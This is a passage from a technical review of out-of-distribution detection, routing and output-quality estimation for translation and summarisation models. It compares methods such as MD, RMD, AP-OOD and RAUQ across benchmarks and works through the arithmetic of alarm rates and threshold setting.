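In the T5 tests, a proxy trained on this gain routed sentences between T5 Small and T5 Large better than one trained on quality alone. The combined system could beat the medium-sized T5 Base at the same speed, or match its quality in less time. However, T5 Base is a weak baseline here, because random routing at the same speed would give a BERTScore of about 68.1 if all sentences took equally long, compared with 68.2 for T5 Base.

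Newer translation systems are often decoder-only, but the hidden state of the last prompt token can replace the encoder states. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses this state to predict how much several sampled answers would differ in meaning, before the model generates any of them. *RouteLMT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to predict the gain from replacing a 0.6-billion-parameter translator with an 8-billion-parameter one. *RouteLMT* also trains a small set of added weights inside the smaller translator, so the method is strictly post-hoc only if the service switches these weights off for translation.

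Luo and colleagues sent 30% of sentences to the large model, in both directions between English and Chinese and between English and Russian. They measured the average gain on these sentences with XCOMET, a neural quality metric with a scale up to 100. Choosing sentences with their router gained 12.1 points, compared with 9.4 for choosing the longest sentences, 5.8 for choosing at random and 19.5 for choosing with perfect knowledge of the gain. Choosing by the entropy of the small model's first output token, which also takes little compute, gained only 7.5. On medical text, which the router had not been trained for, it gained 8.4 points, again about twice as much as choosing at random.

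### What an input-only score misses

Any input-only score, such as input RMD, is the same for every translation of a source. In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025) calculated that even a perfect predictor that ignores the output, the translation system and the target language would have an average Kendall correlation of only 0.224 with human ratings. Their best real predictor reached 0.182. XCOMET, which uses the actual translations but no references, reached 0.221, so current metrics gain little from the output. The 0.224 limit does not apply to a proxy trained for one system and one language pair.

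Some serious errors have little to do with how difficult the source looks. Luo and colleagues describe a headline about "WA's jails" in which the small model kept the abbreviation, while the large one wrongly expanded it to "Western Australia". Of the sentences their router sent to the large model, 8.19% were translated at least 5 points worse than by the small model, compared with 7.10% under random routing. Adding an input-only prediction of the small model's quality left the rate at 8.19%, while scoring the small model's actual translation reduced it to 5.69%.

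That last figure is probably a best case. The average gain with the output check, 16.73 points, equals that of an oracle that ranks the small model's translations by their true quality against human references, which a live service does not have.

In *cascading*, a small model translates every input, a quality-estimation model scores the translations, and a large model retranslates the worst ones. Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues tested this in *Translate Smart, not Hard* (2025) with translation models of 7 and 70 billion parameters. In human evaluations of English-Spanish and English-Japanese, the cascade performed comparably to the large model while using it for only 30% to 50% of the inputs.

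A cascade needs only slightly more computation than input-only routing when the large model is ten times the size of the small one. Farinhas and colleagues approximate the computation per token as proportional to the number of parameters. With models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, their 0.5-billion-parameter quality estimator, and 40% of inputs sent to the large model, a cascade uses the equivalent of $7+0.5+0.4\times70=35.5$ billion parameters per token. Input-only routing uses $0.6\times7+0.4\times70=32.2$ billion, about 9% less, if the router's own computation is negligible. Routing also avoids the delay of translating the inputs sent to the large model twice.

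## Scoring single tokens instead of averages

MD, RMD and the logistic classifier all score only the average of a text's hidden states, so texts with very different token vectors can get the same score. Hofmann and colleagues designed AP-OOD, released in February 2026, to avoid this problem. It replaces the plain average with weighted averages and learns the weights from in-domain data. In their tests without background data, it was by far the best detector for summarisation. It also had the best average result for translation, but at the usual threshold it still missed most unfamiliar sentences.

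### Two texts with the same average

Suppose text A has two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and text B has two tokens with the vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both texts average to (0, 0), so MD and RMD give them the same score, whatever data the Gaussians are fitted to.

Hofmann and colleagues simulated a noisy version of this problem. Each in-domain text had one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD text had one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The averages of both groups clustered around the origin, and MD failed to separate the groups, but AP-OOD separated them perfectly with a single learned vector.

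A simpler remedy is to compute a distance for every token and average the distances instead of the vectors. If all in-domain texts look like A, with a little noise in the second coordinate, a Gaussian fitted to single tokens might have mean (0, 0) and variances 1 and 0.01. Each token of A then has an MD of 1, and each token of B has an MD of $1/0.01=100$. Researchers have used this approach with large language models, but Hofmann and colleagues did not include it among their baselines.

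### Attention pooling

Attention pooling is a weighted average of a text's token vectors in which some tokens count for more than others. The weights depend on a query, a vector $w$ that the detector learns. The better a token's vector matches the query, as measured by their dot product, the more weight the token gets. For a text $Z$ with token vectors $z_1,\dots,z_S$, which can come from the encoder or the decoder, the pooled vector is

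$$\text{AttPool}_\beta(Z,w)=\sum_{s=1}^{S}a_s z_s,\qquad a_s=\frac{e^{\beta w^\top z_s}}{\sum_{r=1}^{S}e^{\beta w^\top z_r}}$$

The number $\beta$ controls how selective the pooling is. At $\beta=0$, all tokens have equal weight and the result is the plain average. At a very large $\beta$, almost all the weight goes to the best-matching token.

With the query (1, 0) and $\beta=1$, the tokens of text A have dot products of 1 and −1, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12 and a pooled vector of (0.76, 0). Both tokens of text B have a dot product of 0, so they get equal weights and the pooled vector is (0, 0), which now differs from text A's.

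AP-OOD uses $M$ queries and compares each pooled vector with the equivalent for the training data:

$$d^2(Z)=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big(w_j^\top\,\text{AttPool}_\beta(Z,w_j)-w_j^\top\,\text{AttPool}_\beta(\tilde Z,w_j)\Big)^2$$

Here $\tilde Z$ is one long sequence containing the tokens of all training texts. If every training text looks like A, the training value in the example is also 0.76. A then has a distance of 0 and B a distance of $(0-0.76)^2\approx 0.58$.

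The formula generalises MD, which is also a sum over directions:

$$\text{MD}(\bar z)=\sum_{j=1}^{D}\big(w_j^\top\bar z-w_j^\top\mu\big)^2,\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\sum_{j=1}^{D}w_jw_j^\top$$

where $\bar z$ is the text's average vector and $D$ is its dimension. One suitable set of $w_j$ consists of the directions in which the training data vary independently, each divided by its standard deviation. AP-OOD therefore has the same form as MD when $\beta=0$ and $M=D$, provided all texts have the same length.

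In the full version, each of the $M$ terms, which Hofmann and colleagues call heads, has $T$ queries instead of one. The softmax then runs over all pairs of a token and a query, so a single head can respond to several kinds of token. In the main tests $M\times T=D$, which gives AP-OOD as many fitted parameters as MD's covariance matrix has entries, about a million for PEGASUS.

### How AP-OOD learns its queries

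The generator stays frozen, and only the queries change during training. Without background data, the loss over $N$ in-domain texts is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d^2(Z_i)-\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log\|w_j\|^2$$

The first term favours queries that give in-domain texts small distances. On its own, it would shrink every query to zero, giving every text a distance of zero. The second term prevents this by penalising short queries.

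The balance is easiest to see at $\beta=0$. If the training averages have variance $v$ along a query's direction, a query of length $r$ contributes $r^2v-\log r^2$ to the loss. This is smallest when $r^2=1/v$, the same scaling that MD uses.

However, the loss has no term that makes the heads differ from each other. At $\beta=0$, every head has its lowest loss in the direction where the training data vary least, whereas MD covers all directions. This may be why AP-OOD with $\beta=0$ did worse than MD on the encoder states of PEGASUS, with a mean AUROC of 0.841 against 0.884. With a positive $\beta$, different starting values can lead heads to different solutions. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed that heads learn largely independently. When they trained a head alone and then alongside a second one, from the same starting values, it ended with identical weights both times.

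The OOD score is $d^2$ minus the sum of the logarithms. That sum is the same for every input, so only $d^2$ affects the ranking. The theoretical justification covers a slightly different score that uses only the most deviant head. If the values for that head follow a normal distribution, an extreme enough score implies that the input's probability is below the threshold $\epsilon$ in the formal definition of an OOD input. Adding up all the heads worked better, with a mean AUROC on encoder states of 0.987 against 0.977.

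Training ran for 1,000 steps of 512 texts each, drawn from 100,000 in-domain texts. Because the method needs every token vector, it handles far more data than MD. If each text had 512 tokens, the 100,000 PEGASUS encodings would take about 210 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers, while their averages would take 0.4 gigabytes.

### Adding background data

AP-OOD can also learn from background data, which Hofmann and colleagues call auxiliary data. It then treats $e^{-d^2}$ as the probability that a text is in-domain and minimises

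$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}=\frac{1}{N+N'}\Big(\sum_{\text{in-domain}}d^2(Z_i)-\lambda\sum_{\text{background}}\log\big(1-e^{-d^2(Z_i)}\big)\Big)$$

where $N'$ is the number of background texts and $\lambda$ is their weight. With $\lambda=1$, a background text with $d^2=0.1$ adds 2.35 to the total in the brackets, and one with $d^2=3$ adds only 0.05. Training therefore pushes background texts away from the in-domain data.

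The new loss needs at least some background texts, because with none it would shrink every query to zero. An operator who has none has to use the first loss, so what Hofmann and colleagues describe as a smooth transition between training with and without background data is not literally one. In the summarisation tests, once there were some background texts, adding more raised the AUROC.

For the version without background data, Hofmann and colleagues did not train the queries on the background corpus, but they did use a held-out part of it to choose $\beta$, $M$ and $T$. They measured how well each setting separated in-domain texts from the held-out texts. The reported results therefore apply to an operator who has some background text to test settings on.

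### Results on summarisation

The generator was PEGASUS fine-tuned on XSum. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, defined here as the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of in-domain inputs. Deep SVDD trains a small neural network to map in-domain embeddings into a tight sphere and scores each input by its distance from the centre. None of these detectors trains on background data.

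| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Encoder states* | | | | | |
| MD | 0.690 / 92.2% | 0.864 / 64.0% | 0.986 / 2.4% | 0.998 / 0.2% | 0.884 / 39.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.543 / 99.4% | 0.738 / 88.5% | 0.945 / 51.3% | 0.988 / 3.1% | 0.804 / 60.6% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.758 / 74.2% | 0.914 / 36.1% | 0.997 / 0.4% | 0.996 / 0.7% | 0.916 / 27.8% |
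| AP-OOD | 0.975 / 12.9% | 0.985 / 5.8% | 0.999 / 0.0% | 0.998 / 0.0% | 0.989 / 4.7% |
| *Decoder states* | | | | | |
| MD | 0.627 / 89.5% | 0.874 / 49.1% | 0.971 / 12.3% | 0.970 / 15.3% | 0.860 / 41.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.742 / 73.4% | 0.867 / 54.3% | 0.958 / 17.3% | 0.973 / 11.0% | 0.885 / 39.0% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.666 / 77.7% | 0.935 / 20.7% | 0.976 / 9.3% | 0.956 / 21.7% | 0.883 / 32.3% |
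| AP-OOD | 0.935 / 29.6% | 0.944 / 28.2% | 0.987 / 3.2% | 0.989 / 4.1% | 0.964 / 16.3% |

AP-OOD improves on MD most for news from other publishers. With encoder states, MD fails to flag 92% of CNN/DailyMail articles, while AP-OOD misses only 13%. MD already detected chat dialogues almost perfectly, which left little room for improvement.

AP-OOD also works better with encoder states than with decoder states, so a news summariser can screen an article before generating anything. With RMD, it had to generate the summary first to get the better score.

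The next table gives the results when the detectors also train on 10,000 pages from C4. Deep SAD is a version of Deep SVDD that uses background texts.

| Score | Encoder: CNN/DailyMail | Encoder: Newsroom | Decoder: CNN/DailyMail | Decoder: Newsroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic classifier | 0.995 / 1.8% | 0.995 / 2.0% | 0.985 / 5.8% | 0.995 / 1.9% |
| RMD | 0.814 / 62.6% | 0.917 / 28.4% | 0.934 / 25.2% | 0.974 / 8.7% |
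| Deep SAD | 0.993 / 1.2% | 0.994 / 1.5% | 0.975 / 8.2% | 0.994 / 1.9% |
| AP-OOD | 0.999 / 0.1% | 0.999 / 0.4% | 0.995 / 2.0% | 0.997 / 1.0% |

AP-OOD is still the best, but the logistic classifier comes close using plain averages. With encoder states, the classifier reached 0.995 on CNN/DailyMail after training only on BBC articles and general web pages, so the averages must contain nearly all the information needed to separate these sources. MD does poorly less because it averages than because of how it weights the directions, so the example of two texts with the same average does not describe the main difficulty here.

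An operator with 10,000 web pages can get most of the benefit from a logistic regression, which is much easier to fit. AP-OOD has its clearest advantage when background text is scarce, but even then the far-shift sets need very little of it. On Reddit TIFU and SAMSum, every method in the second table except RMD was nearly perfect with eight or more background texts.

### Results on translation

For translation, Hofmann and colleagues used their base-size Transformer trained on WMT15 English-French and took background data from ParaCrawl. The table gives the AUROC on the eight OOD sets, with the mean FPR95 in the last row. Only the detector in the last column was trained on background data (100,000 sentences).

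| OOD set | MD, encoder | AP-OOD, encoder | Perplexity | Entropy | AP-OOD, decoder | AP-OOD, encoder, with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 0.933 | 0.956 | 0.913 | 0.749 | 0.944 | 0.974 |
| Koran | 0.745 | 0.785 | 0.718 | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.980 |
| Law | 0.605 | 0.632 | 0.451 | 0.534 | 0.574 | 0.603 |
| Medical | 0.786 | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.505 | 0.787 | 0.813 |
| Subtitles | 0.873 | 0.874 | 0.913 | 0.704 | 0.914 | 0.954 |
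| News discussions, dev | 0.620 | 0.676 | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.923 |
| News discussions, test | 0.624 | 0.695 | 0.734 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.919 |
| News 2014 | 0.491 | 0.564 | 0.592 | 0.710 | 0.646 | 0.899 |
| Mean AUROC | 0.710 | 0.748 | 0.723 | 0.691 | 0.774 | 0.883 |
| Mean FPR95 | 80.5% | 75.3% | 77.1% | 77.9% | 70.4% | 49.4% |

Without background data, AP-OOD's lead is small and uneven. Entropy beats it on the Koran set and the 2014 news. At the 95% setting, the best version of AP-OOD still accepts 70% of the OOD sentences. The lead may be small because a sentence has far fewer tokens than a news article, so averaging hides less information that attention pooling could recover.

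Adding background data helped much more than changing the pooling method. It raised the encoder version's AUROC from 0.564 to 0.899 on the 2014 news and from 0.785 to 0.980 on the Koran set. The logistic classifier and Deep SAD reached mean AUROCs of 0.847 and 0.864 with the same background data and encoder states.

The web sentences gave little or no help on two sets. The AUROC stayed near 0.6 on the law set. On the medical set it rose slightly, from 0.802 to 0.813, but FPR95 worsened from 61.6% to 79.8%. Hofmann and colleagues list the choice of background data as a limitation, because it determines where the detector draws the boundary. With ParaCrawl as the background data, the boundary is evidently in the wrong place for much of the medical text.

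### The 2026 re-test of RMD

The same experiments repeated Ren and colleagues' 2022 RMD test. On the eight translation sets used in both studies, the mean AUROC for RMD with encoder states fell from 0.830 in 2022 to 0.792 in 2026. With decoder states, it fell from 0.819 to 0.791.

| OOD set | MD, 2022 | MD, 2026 | RMD, 2022 | RMD, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 0.828 | 0.933 | 0.959 | 0.882 |
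| Koran | 0.737 | 0.745 | 0.957 | 0.962 |
| Law | 0.511 | 0.605 | 0.389 | 0.301 |
| Medical | 0.704 | 0.786 | 0.840 | 0.672 |
| Subtitles | 0.900 | 0.873 | 0.969 | 0.910 |
| News discussions, dev | 0.671 | 0.620 | 0.866 | 0.886 |
| News discussions, test | 0.670 | 0.624 | 0.863 | 0.876 |
| News 2014 | 0.534 | 0.491 | 0.798 | 0.848 |
| Mean | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.830 | 0.792 |

RMD did slightly better in 2026 on the Koran set and all three news sets. Its mean was lower because it did worse on IT, law, medical and subtitle text, with the largest drop, 0.168, on the medical set.

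On IT, law and medical text, plain MD improved in the re-test while RMD got worse. The distance to the in-domain data therefore became more informative on these sets, and subtracting the background distance removed more of the signal. In 2022 the subtraction raised the AUROC on every set except law, but in 2026 it lowered the AUROC on IT and medical text as well.

Both groups used 100,000 in-domain and 100,000 background sentences, so the number of examples cannot explain the difference. The translation models are a more likely cause, because their training differed in length and optimiser. Training affects where a model places web text relative to medical or legal text, and RMD depends on that placement. Different ParaCrawl samples or test set preparation could also contribute.

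The summarisation results support this explanation. Both groups used the large PEGASUS model fine-tuned on XSum, and RMD with encoder states changed little, from 0.828 to 0.814 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.930 to 0.917 on Newsroom.

The standard deviations in the 2026 results, only 0.007 for RMD on the medical set, understate the uncertainty. They cover five runs, but the perplexity result for the IT set is identical in all five, so the runs evidently used the same translation model. The spread between separately trained models is unknown, and the two RMD columns suggest that it can be large. An operator who retrains a translator should therefore retest the detector as well as refit it.

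The large drop in plain MD with decoder states on CNN/DailyMail may have another cause. Ren and colleagues fitted the in-domain Gaussian to human-written summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues describe taking the decoder states from generated summaries.

### Sensitivity and running cost

The choice of $\beta$ matters most on the hardest test. The table gives results for summarisation with encoder states.

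| β | AUROC, CNN/DailyMail | FPR95, CNN/DailyMail | Mean AUROC, four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.668 | 97.2% | 0.841 |
| 0.03 | 0.891 | 54.0% | 0.948 |
| 0.25 | 0.978 | 11.1% | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.961 | 19.5% | 0.987 |
| 1 | 0.914 | 38.8% | 0.974 |
| 2 | 0.843 | 63.3% | 0.953 |

Hofmann and colleagues call the method relatively insensitive to $\beta$ between 0.25 and 2. This is fair for the mean across the four sets, but the share of CNN/DailyMail articles that pass rises from 11% to 63% over the same range. Someone who fits AP-OOD without background text to help choose $\beta$ could lose much of its advantage on similar news.

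How the queries are divided among heads matters less, unless there are very few heads. With the total fixed at 1,024 queries, 512 heads gave the best mean AUROC, 0.991, and a single head gave 0.893. The single head reached 0.909 on CNN/DailyMail, well above MD, but only 0.814 on the easy chat dialogues. In a separate test with all the XSum training data and 16 times as many fitted numbers, the mean rose to 0.994.

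Hofmann and colleagues also replaced the dot product with Euclidean distance when matching tokens to queries. The mean AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.885 with encoder states and from 0.956 to 0.909 with decoder states.

AP-OOD took 6.6 milliseconds to process a batch of 32 texts with 512 tokens each on an Nvidia A100 GPU. MD took 0.5 milliseconds and the PEGASUS encoder took 28.4. Generating the summaries took almost 35 seconds. AP-OOD therefore added about 23% to the encoder's time but only about 0.02% to the total.

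The second percentage may be too low. The decoder had to generate outputs of a fixed length in this test, and according to the accompanying text, the encoder takes about 10% of total running time, far more than these timings imply. Even if the encoder takes 10%, AP-OOD would add only about 2% to a normal run. AP-OOD's running time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the encoder's grows faster, so the relative overhead falls for longer texts.

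AP-OOD's decisions are hard to interpret. Hofmann and colleagues looked at which tokens received the most weight in one output from each OOD set, and found it difficult to trace the score to any single token or small group of tokens.

### Unfamiliar inputs to decoder-only models

Much translation and summarisation now runs on general-purpose, decoder-only language models. Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on one small such model, Pythia-160M. Its training corpus, the Pile, served as in-domain data. The OOD sets were posts from 4chan and Twitter, company reports, articles on long Covid and clinical notes. The detectors scored only the input, not the generated output.

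AP-OOD had a mean AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.776 for perplexity and 0.678 for MD. But its mean FPR95 was 55.8%, only slightly better than perplexity's 59.3%. On 4chan posts, AP-OOD had an AUROC of 0.880 but failed to flag 88% of the posts.

This test involved neither summarisation nor translation, and Hofmann and colleagues leave large language models to future work. These models' training data can be proprietary, and it is so broad that text outside it is hard to find. The models are also trained in several phases, so it is unclear what should count as in-domain. The BLOOMZ experiment tested unfamiliar inputs in translation, with a best AUROC of 0.71, but it did not measure distances between single token vectors.

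### Token distances as a test of output quality

Most work on token-level scores in large models tries to find *wrong outputs*, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. Vashurin and colleagues describe distance scores as good at spotting OOD inputs, but their LM-Polygraph benchmark tests only selective generation and fact-checking. In their 2025 work on density scores, Vazhentsev and colleagues also aimed at output quality. Their method measures how far each output token lies from the tokens of good answers:

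1. Let the model answer a set of training prompts, and keep only the good answers. For summaries, this means an AlignScore above 0.3.
2. At every layer, fit a Gaussian to the vectors of all tokens in these answers.
3. For a new output, compute the MD of each token at each layer and average over the tokens, which gives one number per layer.
4. Reduce these numbers to their ten main components, and train a linear regression to predict output quality from them.

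A relative version also fits a Gaussian to the tokens that the model generates for background prompts, and subtracts the distance to it.

The first step replaces the model's original training data, which an operator usually cannot get. It also means that a large distance now indicates an output unlike good answers. On two question-answering sets, discarding the poor answers raised the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) by 0.2 to 0.3.

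Distances between single tokens predicted quality better than distances between averages on every dataset except SAMSum, where they were about equal. Part of the advantage may come from having more data points. The XSum experiment used 2,000 training texts with summaries of up to 56 tokens, which gives up to 112,000 token vectors but only 2,000 averages. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 3.1 8B, 2,000 averages are too few for an invertible covariance matrix.

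The table gives the PRR on the three summarisation sets, with AlignScore as the quality measure. SAR compares several sampled outputs. The hybrid uses the probability of the whole output when the token distances look normal, and otherwise combines the ranks of the two scores.

| Score | Llama: XSum | Llama: SAMSum | Llama: CNN/DailyMail | Gemma: XSum | Gemma: SAMSum | Gemma: CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
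| Perplexity | −0.108 | 0.308 | 0.242 | −0.191 | 0.298 | 0.010 |
| Whole-output probability | −0.128 | 0.218 | 0.096 | −0.139 | 0.246 | 0.053 |
| SAR | 0.044 | 0.217 | 0.154 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.117 |
| Relative token distances | 0.181 | 0.282 | −0.004 | 0.239 | 0.282 | 0.063 |
| Relative token distances and probability | 0.179 | 0.408 | 0.016 | 0.273 | 0.362 | 0.058 |
| Hybrid | 0.187 | 0.297 | 0.048 | 0.253 | 0.317 | 0.063 |

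The token distances are close to useless on CNN/DailyMail for both models. They do best on XSum, where subtracting the background matters a lot. Without this subtraction, the PRR of the distances alone falls to 0.062 for Llama and 0.048 for Gemma.

The XSum result needs some caution because perplexity has a negative PRR there, meaning that summaries to which the model assigns higher probability tend to be worse. A regression trained on quality labels can learn to reverse such a signal, but perplexity uses no labels. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found a similar reversal. Its measure of data uncertainty rose with ROUGE on XSum, although higher values went with lower BLEU on German-English translation. Its measure of knowledge uncertainty had the expected negative correlation on XSum (−0.213).

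Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested the methods on a dataset absent from training. On SAMSum, the hybrid's PRR by ROUGE fell from 0.486 to 0.413. This was a smaller drop than the regression's, but it left the hybrid below whole-output probability, which scored 0.452. They did not run this test on XSum or CNN/DailyMail, so it is unclear whether the good XSum result depends on having XSum labels.

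### Attention weights and output length

A newer score avoids both labels and reference data by using the attention weights that a decoder computes anyway. Each decoder layer has several attention heads, and each head sets how strongly a new token draws on every earlier one. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, noticed that certain heads pay less attention to the preceding token when the model generates something false. Their method, RAUQ, picks the head in each layer with the highest average attention to the preceding token. It then computes a confidence for each output token:

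$$c_t=\alpha\,p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)+(1-\alpha)\,a_t\,c_{t-1}$$

Here $a_t$ is the attention weight on the preceding token, and the first token's confidence is its probability. Suppose $\alpha=0.2$ and the first two tokens both have a probability of 0.9. If $a_2=0.8$, the second token's confidence is $0.18+0.576\approx 0.76$. If $a_2=0.1$, its confidence is about 0.25, even though its probability is still 0.9. The final score averages $-\log c_t$ over the output and takes the highest value among the middle layers.

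With Llama 3.1 8B, RAUQ had a PRR of 0.370 on XSum, 0.464 on SAMSum and 0.452 on CNN/DailyMail. On WMT translations, with COMET as the quality measure, its PRR was 0.394 for the 2014 contest and 0.509 for the 2019 contest. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table above, because they cover only abstention rates up to 50%. RAUQ added 0.3% to running time, while methods that sample several outputs added 425% to 820%.

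Perplexity did better than RAUQ on summarisation with Qwen 2.5 7B, and another attention-based score did better with Falcon 3 10B. Methods trained on quality labels did slightly better than RAUQ on the kind of data they were trained on, but much worse on other kinds.

Output length can also distort scores of this type. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) removed the length trend from uncertainty scores and compared the best PRR before and after on eight translation tests. With Llama 3.1 8B and the neural metric MetricX, the best PRR rose from 0.36 to 0.45 on Russian-English text from WMT 2019 and from 0.47 to 0.54 on Czech-English text from WMT 2014. It fell only on Finnish-English, from 0.52 to 0.51. The correction takes almost no computation, so it is worth trying before a more complicated score.

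## What the benchmark scores do and do not show

The choice of test can affect a published score more than the choice of detector. Plain MD on encoder states scored an AUROC of 1.00 on audiobook transcripts in one experiment and 0.49 on the 2014 news set in another. Detectors within one experiment often differ by much less. In the 2026 translation tests, for instance, AP-OOD beat MD by an average of 0.04 when neither trained on background data.

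### How the test designs differ

| Study | Generator | In-domain data | OOD data | Shift | Extra data | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, 2022 | PEGASUS | BBC news | Other news, Reddit stories, forum and chat dialogues | Near and far | 10,000 web pages | AUROC |
| Ren and colleagues, 2022 | Base Transformer, English-French | WMT15 | News, specialised text, subtitles, Reddit comments | Domain | 100,000 web sentence pairs | AUROC |
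| Darrin and colleagues, 2022 | Helsinki translators | News or everyday sentences | Other languages, parliamentary and medical text | Language and domain | None from outside the domain | AUROC; FPR95 (in-domain inputs flagged) |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2023 | mBART translators | News | Shuffled text, French, audiobooks, Reddit comments | Corruption, language and domain | None | AUROC |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2023 | BART summarisers | BBC news, emails, film reviews or debates | The other three sets | Far | None | AUROC |
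| Fathullah and colleagues, 2023 | T5 Large, English-German | Translated talks | News, medical text, Reddit comments, Kyoto articles | Domain | None from outside the domain | AUROC |
| Hofmann and colleagues, 2026 | PEGASUS | BBC news | Other news, Reddit stories, chat dialogues | Near and far | Up to 10,000 web pages, also used to choose settings | AUROC; FPR95 (OOD inputs accepted) |
| Hofmann and colleagues, 2026 | Base Transformer, English-French | WMT15 | News, specialised text, subtitles | Domain | Up to 100,000 web sentence pairs, also used to choose settings | AUROC; FPR95 (OOD inputs accepted) |

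News is in-domain for Vazhentsev and colleagues' translators but out-of-distribution for Fathullah and colleagues' translator. A detector that flagged all news would therefore fail the first test and do well on part of the second.

Scores from different tests are not comparable, even when the OOD data are similar. MD scored 0.75 on Reddit comments with the English-German mBART model, and the proxy scored 0.714 on Reddit comments with T5. The generators and in-domain texts differ, so the higher score does not show that MD is the better detector.

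Averages also depend on the test sets included. In 2022, RMD on encoder states averaged 0.879 on the two sets of news from other publishers and 0.998 on the three far-shift sets. A benchmark with more chat and fewer news articles would give the same detector an almost perfect average. Comparing detectors is safer when done only within one experiment, on the kind of shift the operator expects.

### How many alarms are right

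The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common OOD inputs are, which AUROC does not take into account. Suppose a translation service receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 are OOD. If the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-domain requests, the detector wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 normal ones. If it also misses 59% of the OOD requests, the average for RMD on encoder states in the 2026 translation tests, it catches 82. About one in seven of its 572 alarms is then correct.

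In general, if $\pi$ is the OOD share of traffic, $R$ the share of OOD requests caught and $F$ the share of normal requests flagged, then

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

The next table keeps $R=0.41$ and $F=0.05$ and varies the OOD share.

| OOD share | OOD requests caught | Normal requests flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |
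| 1% | 41 | 495 | 7.6% |
| 2% | 82 | 490 | 14% |
| 10% | 410 | 450 | 48% |
| 30% | 1,230 | 350 | 78% |

Whether one correct alarm in seven is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With 82 correct alarms and 490 false ones, refusing every flagged request is worthwhile only if mishandling an OOD request does at least six times as much harm as wrongly refusing a normal one. A warning label does less harm than a refusal, so more false alarms are acceptable when flagged requests are only labelled.

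Even a better detector would raise mostly false alarms at this threshold. AP-OOD on encoder states missed only 4.7% of OOD inputs in the summarisation tests. At that rate it would catch 191 of the 200 OOD requests, but only 28% of its alarms would be correct. A detector that caught all 200 would reach just 29%, because the 95% pass rate produces 490 false alarms.

The operator therefore has to let more normal requests through. When Darrin and colleagues set the threshold to remove 1% of in-domain inputs, the Rényi score detected 35% of foreign-language sentences. If 200 of 10,000 requests were such sentences, it would flag 70 of them along with 98 normal requests, so 42% of alarms would be correct. At their usual setting, which removes 20% of in-domain inputs, it would flag 166 of them but also about 1,960 normal requests, so only one alarm in 13 would be correct.

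### Which class an FPR95 refers to

The two definitions of FPR95 in the first table have very different consequences for an operator. With an FPR95 of 50% and the same 10,000 requests, a detector catches 100 OOD requests and flags 490 normal ones by Hofmann and colleagues' definition, so about one in six flagged requests is OOD. By Darrin and colleagues' definition, it catches 190 but flags 4,900 normal ones, so about one in 27 is OOD.

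Random guessing gives an FPR95 of 95% under both definitions. Hofmann and colleagues report 98.6% for MD on the encoder states of the 2014 news set, which is slightly worse than guessing.

### Setting a threshold without OOD examples

An operator rarely has examples of the unfamiliar inputs to come, so the usual method fixes the pass rate on in-domain data. It takes three steps:

1. Score a set of in-domain texts that played no part in fitting the detector.
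2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Put the threshold at the score below which the chosen share of texts falls.

With 199 texts and the threshold at the 190th-lowest score, a new text from the same source has a 10 in 200, or 5%, chance of exceeding it. This is an average, and the actual false alarm rate varies between samples of 199 texts with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Using 1,999 texts would reduce that to about 0.5 points.

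The texts used to set the threshold must be new to the detector. Hofmann and colleagues found that AP-OOD with many queries and few heads could overfit a training set of 10,000 texts, giving those texts much smaller distances than other in-domain texts. A threshold based on the training texts would then flag too many normal requests.

Darrin and colleagues chose a pass rate of only 80% because even carefully built datasets can contain many outliers. If 5% of the reference texts are junk with very high scores, a 95% pass rate puts the threshold at the top of the normal scores, so the detector misses more OOD inputs. Cleaning the reference texts is a better remedy than rejecting a fifth of normal traffic.

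This method controls false alarms but gives no information about misses. A service can meet its 5% target exactly while catching almost nothing.

The measured false alarm rate also holds only if the mix of normal traffic stays the same. Suppose 90% of in-domain requests are short articles, of which the detector flags 2%, and 10% are long reports, of which it flags 32%. The overall false alarm rate is then 5%. If long reports grow to 40% of in-domain requests, the rate rises to 14%, even with no new OOD inputs. Separate thresholds for the two kinds of text would prevent this.

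A change in the OOD share is much harder to notice. In the example of 10,000 requests, doubling the OOD requests from 200 to 400 raises the number of alarms only from 572 to 644. Resetting the threshold every week from recent traffic would hide even this increase, because the detector would always flag the same share of requests.

### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that refining the usual detection scores will not fix OOD detection, because these scores measure how far an input's features are from the training data or how confident the model is, not the probability that the input comes from a different source. Their evidence comes mainly from image classifiers.

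A classifier trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped and MD had an AUROC of only 0.537.

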